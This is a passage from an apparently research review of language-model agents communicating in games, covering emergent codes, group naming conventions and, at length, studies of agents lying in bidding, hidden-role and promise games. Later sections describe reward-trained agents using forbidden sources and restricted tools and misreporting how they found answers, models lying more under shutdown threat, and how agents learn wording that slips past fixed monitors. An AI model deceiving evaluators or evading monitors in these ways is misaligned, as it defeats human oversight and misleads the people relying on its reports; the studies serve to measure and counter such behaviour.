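Language models make it easy to test whether a channel helps, because an experimenter can open or close it without retraining them. Unlike the beacon robots, the silent agents here had not come to depend on messages. But the prompts differed in more than the channel. Agents choosing a word were told to send a message that would help them coordinate, while silent agents were told to consider the risk that coordination would fail. Keeping the word-choice prompt but replacing each chosen word with a random one would separate the effect of the message from that of the instructions. Wording alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 0% to 96.7%, but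 the control would be easy to run.

The models are also old. Madmoun and Lahlou write that GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same pattern, but they tested those models in a different game, so it is unclear whether newer models would still fail the silent Stag Hunt.

### Where talk did little

That other game was a public goods game, in which each of four agents gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally. A contributor gets back only 0.4 of each token it puts in, so each agent does best by keeping its own tokens while the others contribute. Afterwards, agents can spend a token to take three from another agent.

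With a one-word channel, contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. The published totals leave some doubt about whether talk did harm. In a version with a multiplier of 4, full contributions pay each agent 80 tokens a round, or 800 over the ten rounds the rules specify. The talking groups contributed everything, yet their reported payoff is exactly 480, which is six rounds' worth. The silent groups' payoffs are too high for them to have played only six rounds. If the talking groups also played only six rounds with the multiplier of 1.6, talk raised payoffs to about 21 tokens a round, compared with 18 for the silent groups.

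Games that pairs play only once provide clearer cases of communication not helping. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports that communication had no discernible effect in Snowdrift, a game in which each player would rather do a shared chore alone than leave it undone. In the Stag Hunt, no channel consistently did best for pairs of agents with selfish personalities. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, natural language lowered cooperation between agents with different personalities. Cheap-talk theory explains why a promise to cooperate shouldn't be believed in that game, but not why exchanging promises would reduce cooperation.

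When a game is repeated, messages can help agents resume cooperation after defections. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes two 30-round Prisoner's Dilemmas in detail. In the one without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to see how its opponent would react. Each then copied the other's last move, but out of step, so one went back to cooperating just as the other retaliated. By round 20 both had given up on cooperation, and they defected until the end. In the game with messages, both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One then wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and in round 18 they did. Two games are too few to show how often this happens.

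Developers use groups of models more often for ordinary work than for games. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, tested five designs in which three agents discuss problems in mathematics, general knowledge and code. They labelled the parts of every message and then hid one kind of content at a time. Hiding either the reasoning or the passages in which agents checked an answer significantly lowered performance. This shows that the groups relied on that content, but not that a group does better than an agent working alone. Hiding passages also left visible gaps in the text, which may themselves have confused the models.

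### Codes made to order

To study new codes, experimenters have to stop models from using English. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of gpt-5.4-mini play 200 rounds of a referential game. The game has eight objects, each red or blue, round or square, and large or small. In each round, the sender sees four of them, with one marked as the target, and sends a short string of letters. The receiver sees the same four objects and picks one, and then both learn which was the target. Without messages, the receiver would be right 25% of the time.

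The models' weights never change, so the agents can learn only from what their prompts include from earlier rounds. Every agent saw its last 20 rounds, and the researchers compared five designs for what else it could keep. The table gives the average accuracy over the last 50 rounds in three runs, with 27 possible messages.

| Extra memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Public table of codes that have worked | 82.7% |
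| None | 66.0% |
| Private notebook, rewritten every round | 65.3% |
| Private list, edited one entry at a time | 52.7% |
| The same list plus a general note | 46.0% |

A program compiled the public table and both agents could read it, so they didn't have to reach much of the agreement themselves. The private lists did badly because outdated and conflicting entries accumulated.

The notebook did better with other sets of messages. With 25 possible messages, agents with notebooks reached 86.7%, compared with 74.7% for agents without extra memory. Talebirad and colleagues conclude that memory design matters more than the number of messages. But the 25 messages had two letters each, while the 27 had three. Notebook agents' scores differed by 21 percentage points between those two conditions, more than the 12-point difference between memory designs with 25 messages. Message length may matter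 at least as much as memory, though three runs per condition are too few to tell.

With exactly eight messages for eight objects, both designs averaged 54.2%. Over eight seeds, runs either reached at least 66% or stayed at 56% or below. If two objects share a message, another message goes unused, much as in the partial-pooling trap in Lewis games.

Accuracy also overstates how well these codes distinguish objects. Suppose every object shares its message with one other object. The other object is among the four candidates only three times in seven. When it is, the receiver guesses right half the time, so the sender and receiver still score 79% overall. Most senders used six or fewer distinct messages for the eight objects. Some also kept giving old messages new meanings, so the receiver's past experience was no help in interpreting them.

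The prompts instructed the sender to use the same message for the same object and different messages for different objects, and the receiver to learn the sender's conventions. Urn learners have to discover both habits by trial and error. Because the prompts had already solved much of the joint exploration problem, these agents only had to agree on the details, which makes their remaining errors more surprising.

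### Two models and a third that writes their instructions

When both agents are copies of one model, their code may depend on shared weights. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* avoids this problem by using GLM-5 as the sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the receiver. The sender describes one of 4,096 four-letter strings in a 12-symbol message, using only two kinds of symbol, and the receiver tries to pick the string from eight candidates. Both learn only whether the pick was right. From time to time, a third model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads each agent's scored rounds separately and rewrites that agent's instructions.

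Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. A stricter baseline is 58.9%, which a receiver can reach without the code for any letter. Using only the fact that each letter has its own block of symbols, it can rule out candidates whose letters repeat in a different pattern from the blocks in the message. The table shows accuracy on strings the agents had never used in play.

| Instructions | Without memory | With the last 19 rounds in view |
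|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.3% | 24.6% |
| Rewritten while agents had memory | 90.6% | 89.2% |
| Rewritten while agents had no memory | 45.1% | – |

The best pair kept its score when the experimenters removed the memory, because the code was now in the instructions. Both sets of instructions numbered the eight letters and wrote each number in binary. The players came from different developers, but the same model wrote both sets of instructions, and binary numbering is an obvious choice for it. When the agents had no memory during the rewriting, this wasn't enough to give them a shared code. The sender's instructions contained a clean code, but the receiver's instructions were not to assume one.

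In a harder game, the message was one symbol too short to give each letter its own block. The pair could still succeed by reading the whole string of letters as a base-six number and converting it to binary. At first the best accuracy was 11.2%, against a baseline of 5.6%. When the experimenters gave the receiver the sender's rule, its accuracy rose from 6.0% to 96.8%. The receiver hadn't been able to work out the rule itself, partly because its memory held only about one successful round on average.

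The researchers then penalised sender instructions that reused messages, kept successful rounds in the receiver's memory, and optimised the sender first. The sender settled on a usable rule in four of seven attempts. With a sender that had a usable rule, the receiver learned the whole rule in one of ten runs when Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote its instructions, and in four of four when GPT-5.6 Sol did. The players were the same in both cases, so success depended heavily on which model rewrote the instructions.

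Both studies show that pretrained models can settle on a code that neither was given. These models have an advantage over networks trained from scratch because they have already learned what a code is, how to count in binary and why ambiguity is bad.

### New words for pictures

*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* tests whether agents that already use English can improve on it. The sender describes one of ten images, and the receiver has to find it. The models were GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL-72B, Pixtral-12B and Llama-4 Maverick, with 300 rounds per condition. In the baseline condition, the sender used ordinary language. In another, it was prompted to invent a concise vocabulary for the ten images first.

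With descriptions of about ten characters, GPT-4o pairs identified flags 89% of the time using the invented vocabulary and 79% using ordinary language. The invented vocabulary also helped with photographs, but not consistently with scenes of several geometric objects. The description length doesn't include the dictionary, so the advantage is smaller if the sender has to pass the dictionary on. GPT-4o's dictionaries averaged 10.6 entries, about one per image, so a message often only had to name an entry.

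In a third condition, the prompt also asked for a code that outsiders would find hard to follow. Here the researchers compared receivers that got the sender's vocabulary with receivers that made up their own from the same images. The table shows the results for flags, with GPT-4o as the sender. Guessing would score 10%.

| Receiver | Given the sender's vocabulary | Made its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 71% |
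| Qwen2-VL | 94% | 43% |
| Pixtral | 88% | 22% |

By the reasoning for Lewis games, separately formed codes should do no better than guessing. These did better because two copies of GPT-4o have the same weights and were looking at the same images under similar prompts, so they tended to invent similar words. The scores also include whatever a receiver could guess from fragments of ordinary language. People and models that didn't know the invented codes generally understood them less well than partners that shared them, but still understood them in part. The code in the previous experiment is easier to inspect, since anyone with access to the agents' instructions can read it there.

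### How a group settles on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies agreement in larger groups. In each interaction, two of the 24 agents are chosen at random, and each picks a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five interactions but isn't told that it belongs to a group. The letters have no meaning, so the agents don't pass information as they would in a signalling game. The experiment can therefore show how a group comes to share an arbitrary choice, but not whether a communication channel is useful.

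All four models tested reached a shared letter, three of them by the 15th round of play across the group. In tests with two letters, Q and M, single Llama-3.1-70B agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. This suggests that groups reach agreement because a letter that gets slightly ahead produces more matches, which lead more agents to stick with it.

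New agents chose about evenly between M and Q, but groups were more likely to settle on M. The preference appeared once agents had a history. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time, while an agent in the mirror-image situation chose Q only 45.1% of the time. By the third interaction, the share choosing M had risen from 50.8% to 56.3%, and it kept growing in later interactions. Testing agents in isolation would therefore have missed a preference that decided what the group did.

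The researchers then added agents that always used the losing letter to groups that had already agreed on the other. The minority needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% with Llama-3-70B to 67% with Llama-2-70b, and also depended on which letter the group had started with. Experiments with people point to about 25%. The 2% is a single agent in a group of 48, but the agents in that group remembered only three interactions, so the two extremes aren't strictly comparable. A wider test in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that a 20% minority was enough with two models, while five needed 30% or more. With two others, no minority tested was large enough, and with two more, no convention formed.

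Barrie and Törnberg suspect that the models were reproducing known results. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that every model they asked treated the game as having a single opponent. If agents locked in their first success, different pairs would get stuck on different letters and the group would never agree. They also argue that a memorised script wouldn't let a minority overturn a convention. This is less convincing, because an agent using a known strategy of adapting to its partners would also follow a persistent minority. Prior knowledge may well explain the agents' general strategy, but it doesn't easily explain why a group of agents with no initial preference favours M.

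### When separate groups agree

This hidden preference affects whether separately formed groups would understand each other. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reviews a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), which found that interaction can strengthen or reverse a preference that individual agents have, or create one where they have none. Larger groups have stronger preferences, and above a certain size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. That size ranges from two agents to around ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the pair of words.

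Two large groups of the same model could therefore form their conventions separately and still match, although the argument from n! equally good codes implies that they would match only by chance. The model's quirks make one option stand out to every agent, as the odd lever did in Other-Play. But larger groups may also fail to agree at all. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites experiments in which agents agreed on arbitrary choices only when the group was smaller than a limit that depended on the model.

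Groups built from different models have no such guarantee, because they favour different letters. Pretraining lets agents from different developers understand each other at once in English, as in the Stag Hunt, but when they have to invent a vocabulary, they do much better with copies of themselves. The gap between GPT-4o's 71% and Pixtral's 22% partly reflects ability, since Pixtral did badly at the image game even in ordinary language. Qwen2-VL is a fairer comparison. It scored 94% with GPT-4o's vocabulary and 43% with its own, so most of its difficulty came from not sharing the code.

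## Language-model agents with reasons to deceive

Language models can lie in English, so experimenters can study deception without waiting for agents to develop a code. They only have to give the agents something to gain from misleading each other. But we learn less from an agent that lies because its prompt recommends lying than from one whose prompt contains only a goal, or one that starts lying after finding out what earns rewards.

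### Bidding for a contract

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is a junior developer who charges at least $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other is a senior architect who needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly promise to meet both requirements. A client agent reads their messages and picks a winner without seeing either bidder's true costs and limits.

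GPT-4o played the client. It also served as an auditor, comparing each statement with the speaker's true profile, and its findings gave three scores:

- Deception rate is the share of sessions in which the bidder makes at least one false claim.
- Deception intensity is the average number of distinct false claims per session.
- Deception density is the share of the bidder's turns that contain a false claim.

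If a bidder speaks five times and makes two false claims in its first turn and one in its third, the session counts as deceptive, with an intensity of 3 (the number of false claims) and a density of 40% (the share of turns that contain one). Two people checked 50 sessions. They chose the same winner as GPT-4o 96% of the time, and their labels for which turns were deceptive largely matched its labels.

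In the default condition, bidders had instructions to highlight their strengths and persuade the client, with no mention of lying. In the other condition, their instructions allowed them to misrepresent their costs or abilities if that would help them win. One bidder then played a five-round session, reflected on the outcome and rewrote its instructions. Each agent revised its instructions only once, and the models' weights never changed, though Ying and colleagues call this evolution. The table averages the results for the six models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-Max.

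| | Lying not mentioned: before | After revision | Lying allowed: before | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a false claim | 88% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Turns with a false claim | 48% | 63% | 67% | 76% |
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% | 7% | 41% |

The models lied in most sessions even when nobody had told them they could. For every model, permission to lie raised the share of turns with a false claim, and revision raised that share both with and without permission.

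The win rates are harder to trust. The "before" scores come from single-message bids, so the first and third rows should be identical by definition, yet they are 88% and 48%. And although the client had to choose one of the two bidders, no model won more than 12% of these contracts as first bidder or 8% as second. We therefore can't tell from the jump to 37% how much revision helped, let alone how much of that was due to lying.

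Longer debates between different models are a better test, because there the two bidders' win rates do add up to 100%. Seven pairings debated in each of two conditions, giving 14 cases. The winner had the higher share of deceptive turns in 8 of them, about what chance would produce. It made more false claims in 11 cases, fewer in two and equally many in one, but the difference was never more than half a claim per session. The second bidder also won 10 of the 14 cases, and the paper reports each pairing in only one order, so an advantage of going second could explain some of these results.

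Ying and colleagues argue that restraint works better than indiscriminate lying, because Kimi won 80% of its contracts against Qwen when the prompt didn't mention lying and only 66% when it allowed lying. But Qwen was also allowed to lie, and its wins rose by exactly as much as Kimi's fell. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether either model would have done better by lying less.

In a smaller test with ten scenarios and three models, the researchers added advice before the revision. With advice to deceive, Kimi won 90% of the time. With advice to be honest, Gemini won every contract, and false claims appeared in only about 40% of turns. However, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session when advised to be honest, more than the roughly 3.7 made after revision without advice. Ying and colleagues define this number as a count of false claims, so the agents apparently told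 more lies in fewer turns, although the researchers interpret it as the rhetorical effort that honesty demands. The experiment therefore offers little evidence about how a truly honest bidder would do.

The study offers better evidence that the lies weren't simply mistakes. When the researchers asked agents to assess their own statements, those that had revised without advice admitted every deception the auditor had found. Gemini and Qwen missed about 30% after being advised to deceive. Some agents also excused their deception. Kimi, for example, called its misleading statements "bluffing".

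In theory, the bidders' false promises shouldn't work for long. Every bidder wants the client to choose it, whatever its true costs. In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, senders that all want the same response can only send messages that carry no information, and more rounds of free talk don't help. Debate between the bidders wouldn't help, since neither knows the other's profile. But the client in this experiment never finds out who lied, and it is instructed to check whether a bidder has promised to meet the requirements. The results therefore show how agents behave toward a client that rewards promises and can't learn to distrust them.

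### Evasion in Among Us

In the party game Among Us, most players are crewmates, who win by completing tasks or by voting out all the impostors. The impostors secretly kill crewmates and win once they are as numerous as the remaining crew. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 text-based games with four to eight players, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crewmate and impostor numbers. Copies of Llama 3.2 played every role. The agents knew their roles, their goals and the rules. Nobody instructed impostors to lie, but lying could help them avoid being voted out.

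Gemini was then used to sort the agents' statements in meetings into types of deception. It labelled 91.2% of them as equivocation (vague or noncommittal language), 2.2% as falsehoods and 0.7% as concealment, and couldn't classify the rest. On a sample of 50 statements, its labels matched those of human coders 86% of the time, while the human coders agreed with each other 73% of the time.

The 91% figure doesn't show that impostors were evasive that often, because the scheme, which Gemini also applied to crewmates, had no label for an honest statement. In a separate analysis, Gemini classified about 98% of all statements as directives, such as a proposal to check a particular room. Such a proposal is neither true nor false, so equivocation may have been the closest label available. Factual assertions made up 1.7% of impostors' statements and 0.5% of crewmates'. Outright falsehoods were rare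 largely because the agents seldom asserted anything.

No type of deception predicted who won. Equivocation made up 93.4% of the labelled statements in winning games and 90.5% in losing ones, and the mix of types didn't differ significantly. The number of impostors and the number of players voted out mattered much more. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.57), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But every ejection requires a meeting, which produces more statements, so longer games could also explain the correlation.

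Impostors may lie more when somebody asks them a direct question. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) placed models in a hidden-role game with an invented history, at a moment when a lie about their team could win. All 38 models lied at least once, so the behaviour is widespread, though the result doesn't show how often any one model would lie. The Among Us result, which comes from a single model, may therefore not reflect a general preference for evasion over lying.

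### Letters written to persuade

An agent can also mislead through its policy for what it discloses. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended the professor's recommendation letters and the prosecutor's case from earlier sections to ordinary text. In their third problem, police announce which miles of road they patrol. Suppose that 10 officers each patrol one mile of a 100-mile road, and that the fine is five times what a driver gains by speeding on one mile. Drivers then obey the limit only where the chance of meeting an officer is at least 20%. With no information, they put the chance at 10% and speed everywhere. If the police honestly list the 10 patrolled miles, drivers obey only on those. If the police list those 10 miles and 40 unpatrolled ones, each listed mile has a 20% chance of a patrol, and drivers obey on all 50.

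Li and colleagues searched for prompts that earned high rewards, rather than training the models' weights. Each sender prompt specified features of the message, such as its tone, and each receiver prompt shaped how the receiver responded. The procedure estimated how every sender prompt performed against every receiver prompt, then had a language model propose a better prompt for each side, and repeated this until it found no new prompts for either side. They represented commitment by including the sender's chosen features in the receiver's prompt.

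The sender therefore learned its policy from reward, with two aids. The first was a penalty on messages that the receiver would do better not to follow. The second was feedback on drafts, added because models trained to be helpful and honest had trouble hiding anything. Another model rated how well each draft obscured the truth, and the sender then revised the draft. Removing the penalty changed the final result considerably, but removing the feedback made little difference.

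The researchers tried three settings. In the first, a language model scored how strongly each message supported one conclusion, and the method converted the score to one of two signals, such as "recommend" or "don't recommend". The senders learned to lie selectively, much as in the theoretical solution. In the second, messages remained free text, and performance was slightly worse. Senders still described strong students, guilty defendants and patrolled roads accurately, as their own interests also required.

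In the third setting, the same receiver remembered earlier rounds. The sender leaned toward honesty at first, then learned that lying benefited it, and later that too much lying made the receiver retaliate. After several swings between honesty and lying, lying settled at a relatively low level, which fits the theory of repeated play.

Hiding the sender's chosen features from the receiver had little effect on lying in the second setting. This result fits the theory less well, because a prosecutor who can't commit should be unable to persuade the judge at all. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction can build a reputation that replaces commitment. Their search procedure may also replace it, because it repeatedly adjusts the receiver to the sender's current policy.

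### Changing the payoffs, the timing and the number of rounds

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested 18 models in simple two-player games without instructing them to deceive. The model chose A or B and sent a free-text message, and then the other player chose. In the main condition, the players had opposed interests, so a truthful message would hurt the model if the other player believed it. The researchers then changed one thing at a time, making the game cooperative, setting every reward to zero, or having the other player choose first so that the message could no longer affect the outcome.

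A message counted as a misrepresentation if it contradicted the model's actual choice. Every model misrepresented its choice in at least some conditions, and models were generally more likely to do so when it could benefit them. Models that reasoned better tended to misrepresent their choices more.

To study repetition, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had five agents play ten rounds of six games. In each round, an agent planned privately, announced an action and then chose one. All the agents then saw the choices, so they could tell when someone had broken an announcement. The prompt told agents to maximise their outcome and asked separately what they would do and what they would announce. It neither told them to lie nor forbade it, though the separate questions hinted that the two answers could differ. A program can detect broken announcements without a judge by comparing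 each announcement with the action.

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. If all order the cheap dish, each earns 3 points, and if all order the expensive one, each earns 2. But a diner who switches alone to the expensive dish gains 3.8 points, because the others pay most of the extra cost. In the public goods game, agents likewise gain by letting others contribute. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one agent has to make a sacrifice or everybody loses.

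| Five copies of one model | Broken announcements, first round | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-Opus-4.6, diners | 100% | 6% in the second round, then 12% to 28% |
| GPT-5.2, public goods | 97% to 100% | 1% by the ninth round |
| GPT-5.2, diners | 90% to 100% | 90% to 100% throughout |
| GPT-5.2, volunteers | 10% | 33% to 38% from the fifth round |

Repeating the game often made agents more truthful, but not always. The GPT-5.2 diners that kept lying rated each other's trustworthiness at about 1 on a scale of 1 to 5. Once nobody believes the announcements, lying neither helps nor hurts the liar, so the announcements are close to babbling. More truthful announcements didn't always bring cooperation. When one Claude agent dined with four GPT agents, all of them at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they announced the expensive dish truthfully,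 but they still earned 2 points each.

A broken announcement isn't necessarily deceptive in the sense of benefiting the sender at the receiver's expense. Five Llama-4-Maverick agents broke 98.4% of their announcements in this game by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and they all earned almost 3 points. But Llama did badly among other models. A single Llama agent with four Claude agents earned 0.02 points per round, compared with 2.62 for the Claude agents. Given the payoffs, it must have ordered the cheap dish about half the time while they ordered the expensive one.

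Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other models treat them as cheap talk. This doesn't easily explain why agents in all-Llama groups ordered the cheap dish even though the other agents had announced the expensive one. Llama may simply have been more inclined to order the cheap dish. Replacing the other agents' announcements with random ones would help distinguish these explanations.

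Models also seem less willing to break a promise when doing so hurts others. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested nine models in one-off versions of these games. Agents broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when the gain would come at the group's expense. The two kinds of opportunity arose mostly in different games, so the harm to others may not explain the whole difference. The researchers also assigned the promises and told each model what it had supposedly announced, so the experiment measures willingness to break a promise but not willingness to make a misleading one.

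Incentives also affect deception outside these games. *DecepEval* (2026) gave nine models tasks that required software tools and separately varied conditions such as incentives and pressure. Incentives produced the most deceptive reporting in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the least in seven. Both DeepSeek models deceived more than 70% of the time under every condition. In a guessing game described in *Lying to Win* (2026), no model deceived its opponent when there was no threat, even when told that it could win or lose. Some models did deceive when threatened with shutdown.

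### Are the models playing a part?

All these agents get their goals from a prompt. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that giving a character a goal doesn't give that goal to the model playing the character. A person who reads out a misleading script may deceive the audience, but someone else devised the deception. Likewise, a model trained on many stories about bluffing salespeople and cornered impostors may be continuing a familiar kind of story.

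Shkolnikov also warns that something can look like a lie by accident. For example, a machine might flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it would trade and deny it, but it wouldn't choose the denial for its effect on anyone.

The experiments that vary incentives answer this second worry fairly well. A model that answered at random would lie equally often whether or not it benefited from lying, and Taylor and Bergen's models generally did not. In experiments with two families of open models, Shkolnikov found that what a recipient knows can causally affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. The lies also don't depend on loaded names. When *The Secret Agenda* replaced its "Fascist" and "Liberal" teams with "Snails" and "Slugs", all six models tested still lied at least once.

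These findings are compatible with the claim about roles. Characters in fiction also lie more when they have something to gain, so a model that imitates them well should respond to incentives too. Shkolnikov accepts that such behaviour can do harm, and objects only to treating it as proof that a model developed a deceptive strategy of its own. If the lying comes from the role, changing the role could greatly change how much a model lies, and rates measured with impostors or bidders may not apply to agents with other jobs.

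Shkolnikov's argument is a more serious problem for guessing games. If a model never writes down the object it has supposedly chosen, its later answers can't prove that it chose one. An inconsistent answer in *Lying to Win* might therefore mean that the model had no object in mind to lie about, although this wouldn't explain why a threat of shutdown made inconsistency more common. Experiments that record an action before the model reports on it avoid the problem.

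### Exaggeration that a listener can undo

*Truthful AI Advisors* compares models with theory most directly. Eight models played the scout's part in Crawford and Sobel's game, with biases from 0 to 0.12. The prompt explained both sides' payoffs and didn't instruct the sender to mislead. With a bias of 0.04, a stable code can have at most four messages. The models typically reported the true number plus their bias instead of sending vague messages. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Asking the models to maximise their payoff, or telling them that honesty was important, made almost no difference.

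A courier who knows the habit can subtract the bias and find the right spot. The study's statistical receiver learned to do this from the recorded messages, so the senders gained nothing by exaggerating. Their messages carried 82% to 96% of the maximum information on the study's scale, while the most informative equilibria would carry 18% to 53%. Information fell as the bias grew, but far less than theory predicts.

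The newer reasoning models could produce the vague code when the prompt included the number of intervals in the code. They named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, while the older models almost never did. But this hint made senders worse off in 29 of 32 cases, because a sender gains nothing from being vague when the receiver can already undo the exaggeration. We can't tell from this what the models would do if being vague helped the sender.

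Taylor and Bergen's models behaved similarly. When interests are directly opposed, a rational listener ignores free messages, so a lie gains nothing. The models still lied more in that condition, as though the other player would believe them. Game theory predicts fairly well when these agents are tempted to mislead, but it is worse at predicting what they send, because its equilibria assume that the sender expects the listener to recognize its incentive to lie.

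## What the deception results mean for the safety of communicating agents

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) listed as open questions whether agents with partly conflicting interests can trust each other's messages, detect dishonesty, and protect the channel they share. On the first question, experiments now show fairly clearly that agents can't rely on honesty by default. Selfish networks and language models have both misled their partners when doing so benefited them, without anyone telling them to.

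The evidence on detection is mixed. Blumenkamp and Prorok's cooperative agents recovered almost all their losses once they could keep learning, and a statistical receiver undid the exaggerations in *Truthful AI Advisors*. But both had many messages to learn from, which a receiver that meets a sender only once would not have.

Theory gives good reasons to expect that penalties, repeated dealings and commitment will help protect the channel from deception. There is much less evidence that unenforced norms will. In the adviser game, telling models that honesty was important changed almost nothing.

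Dafoe and colleagues also warned that some of the skills needed for cooperation are useful for deception. An agent whose partner has reason to be suspicious must learn which messages others will take as honest, and a liar needs the same knowledge. Taylor and Bergen found that better reasoners misrepresented their choices more often, which fits this warning, although the finding measures how often models mislead rather than how well.

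### Who gains, and compared with what

An easy first check is whether a sender would gain if the receiver believed something false. An agent that reports its own progress to a manager that shuts down slow agents has a motive to exaggerate, while one that reports the weather to the same manager probably doesn't. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's grid tasks, a selfish agent's messages stopped making a difference once agents no longer competed for the same cells.

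This check covers only the motives designers know about. Language models also bring habits from their training, and some models, such as the DeepSeek models in *DecepEval*, often mislead regardless of the incentives. Removing the motive should lower the risk of deception, but we can't assume it eliminates the risk.

Designers should also compare each party's result with what it would get without communication, because one party can end up worse off even when the total is good, as happened in the game with two targets on a circle. Dafoe and colleagues think skill at cheap talk probably helps cooperation more than coercion, because an agent can ignore a cheap-talk channel that doesn't benefit it on balance. But the agent has to find out whether listening helps it, and the client in the bidding experiment never did.

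A channel can pass this test even when the sender lies, as the professor did in the recommendation letters. Comparing it with a channel that has an honest sender would show how much worse the receiver does because of the lies, but that would require building an honest sender first.

Both communicating agents can also gain at someone else's expense. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of sellers who collude on prices. Anyone who compared outcomes only for the agents on the channel would count the sellers' messages as a success.

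### The evaluator as a receiver

Developers often train agents by scoring their final answers, without checking everything the agents did to produce them. The evaluator is then the receiver in a signalling game, where the state is the full record of what the agent did, the message is its answer, and the action is the score. The agent gains whenever bad conduct produces an answer that looks good.

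Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained three small open models in settings like this:

- In SearchQA, the model answers factual questions by searching, but it can also reach a forbidden source that has the correct answers.
- In WebShop, it buys products from an online catalogue, and two restricted tools would make the job easier.
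- In the role-play, it is a professional with something to hide, such as a mistake or a secret commission, and a user asks about it.

The table gives the range across the three models.

| Measure | Before training | Trained for reward | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA: used the forbidden source | 0.1–0.9% | 99.7–100% | 0% |
| SearchQA: used it and presented the answer as ordinary search | 0–0.1% | 5–15% | 0% |
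| SearchQA: succeeded without it | 16–33% | 0% | 38–47% |
| WebShop: restricted tool uses per episode | 1.4–5.2 | 1.0–1.2 | 0 |
| WebShop: succeeded without them | 0% | 0–2% | 67–86% |
| Role-play: deceptive answers | 69–88% | 31–93% | 6–9% |

Li and colleagues write that reward training drove deception to nearly 100% in all three tasks, but only the SearchQA results show this clearly. In the role-play, deception rose slightly for Gemma-3-4B and fell for both Qwen models, from 69% to 31% for the larger one. In WebShop, all three models used the restricted tools less often after training, though one use per episode could still mean they cheated nearly every time.

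Even in SearchQA, most of the increase was in rule-breaking rather than false reporting. An agent has little need to lie about how it found an answer if its score depends only on the answer.

The remedy adds a second model, the monitor, which reads the full record. To accuse the agent, the monitor must name a deceptive act, quote the evidence and explain the connection. A simple text search checks that the quotations are real, and a third model, the verifier, then judges whether the evidence supports the accusation. The agent loses reward for accusations that the verifier upholds, and the monitor loses reward for unsupported ones. The monitor learns faster than the agent so that it can keep up with new ways of cheating.

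False accusations weaken deterrence as much as missed cheating does. Suppose the evaluator gives a cheating agent 0.9 and an honest one 0.4. Penalties deter cheating only if cheating raises the agent's expected penalty by more than 0.5. If 80% of cheating agents and no honest ones are penalized, each penalty has to exceed 0.625. But if half of the honest agents are penalized too, cheating raises the chance of a penalty by only 30 percentage points, and each penalty has to exceed 1.67.

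Something like this may explain what happened when Li and colleagues left out the text search. The monitor caught 98% of the deception, but the verifier approved about half of the flawed claims it checked. The agent ended up using the forbidden source 99.9% of the time.

Monitors that didn't learn also did badly. With one, deception fell at first and then rose sharply, because training reinforced whatever wording got past the monitor. Training against a fixed lie detector can therefore make an agent better at lying. But a trained monitor didn't need to be as capable as the agent. Qwen2.5-3B supervised the larger Qwen3-8B about as well as a monitor of the agent's size.

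Li and colleagues prove that honest conduct follows if penalties are large enough and the verifier's worst-case error stays below half of the monitor's reward for a correct accusation. The weakest assumption in practice is that the monitor sees everything. Using a forbidden tool leaves a clear trace in the record, but a plan that the agent never writes down may not. If the record is incomplete, the agent can mislead the monitor as it can any other receiver.

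### Problems that nobody reports

Withholding information is a separate risk from lying, and it is harder to detect because there is no false statement to compare with the facts. The unrelated robots kept their lights off near food, and the first agent in the negotiation game hid its offers, because each did better that way. In a team with a shared goal, important information can go missing even though no agent gains from hiding it.

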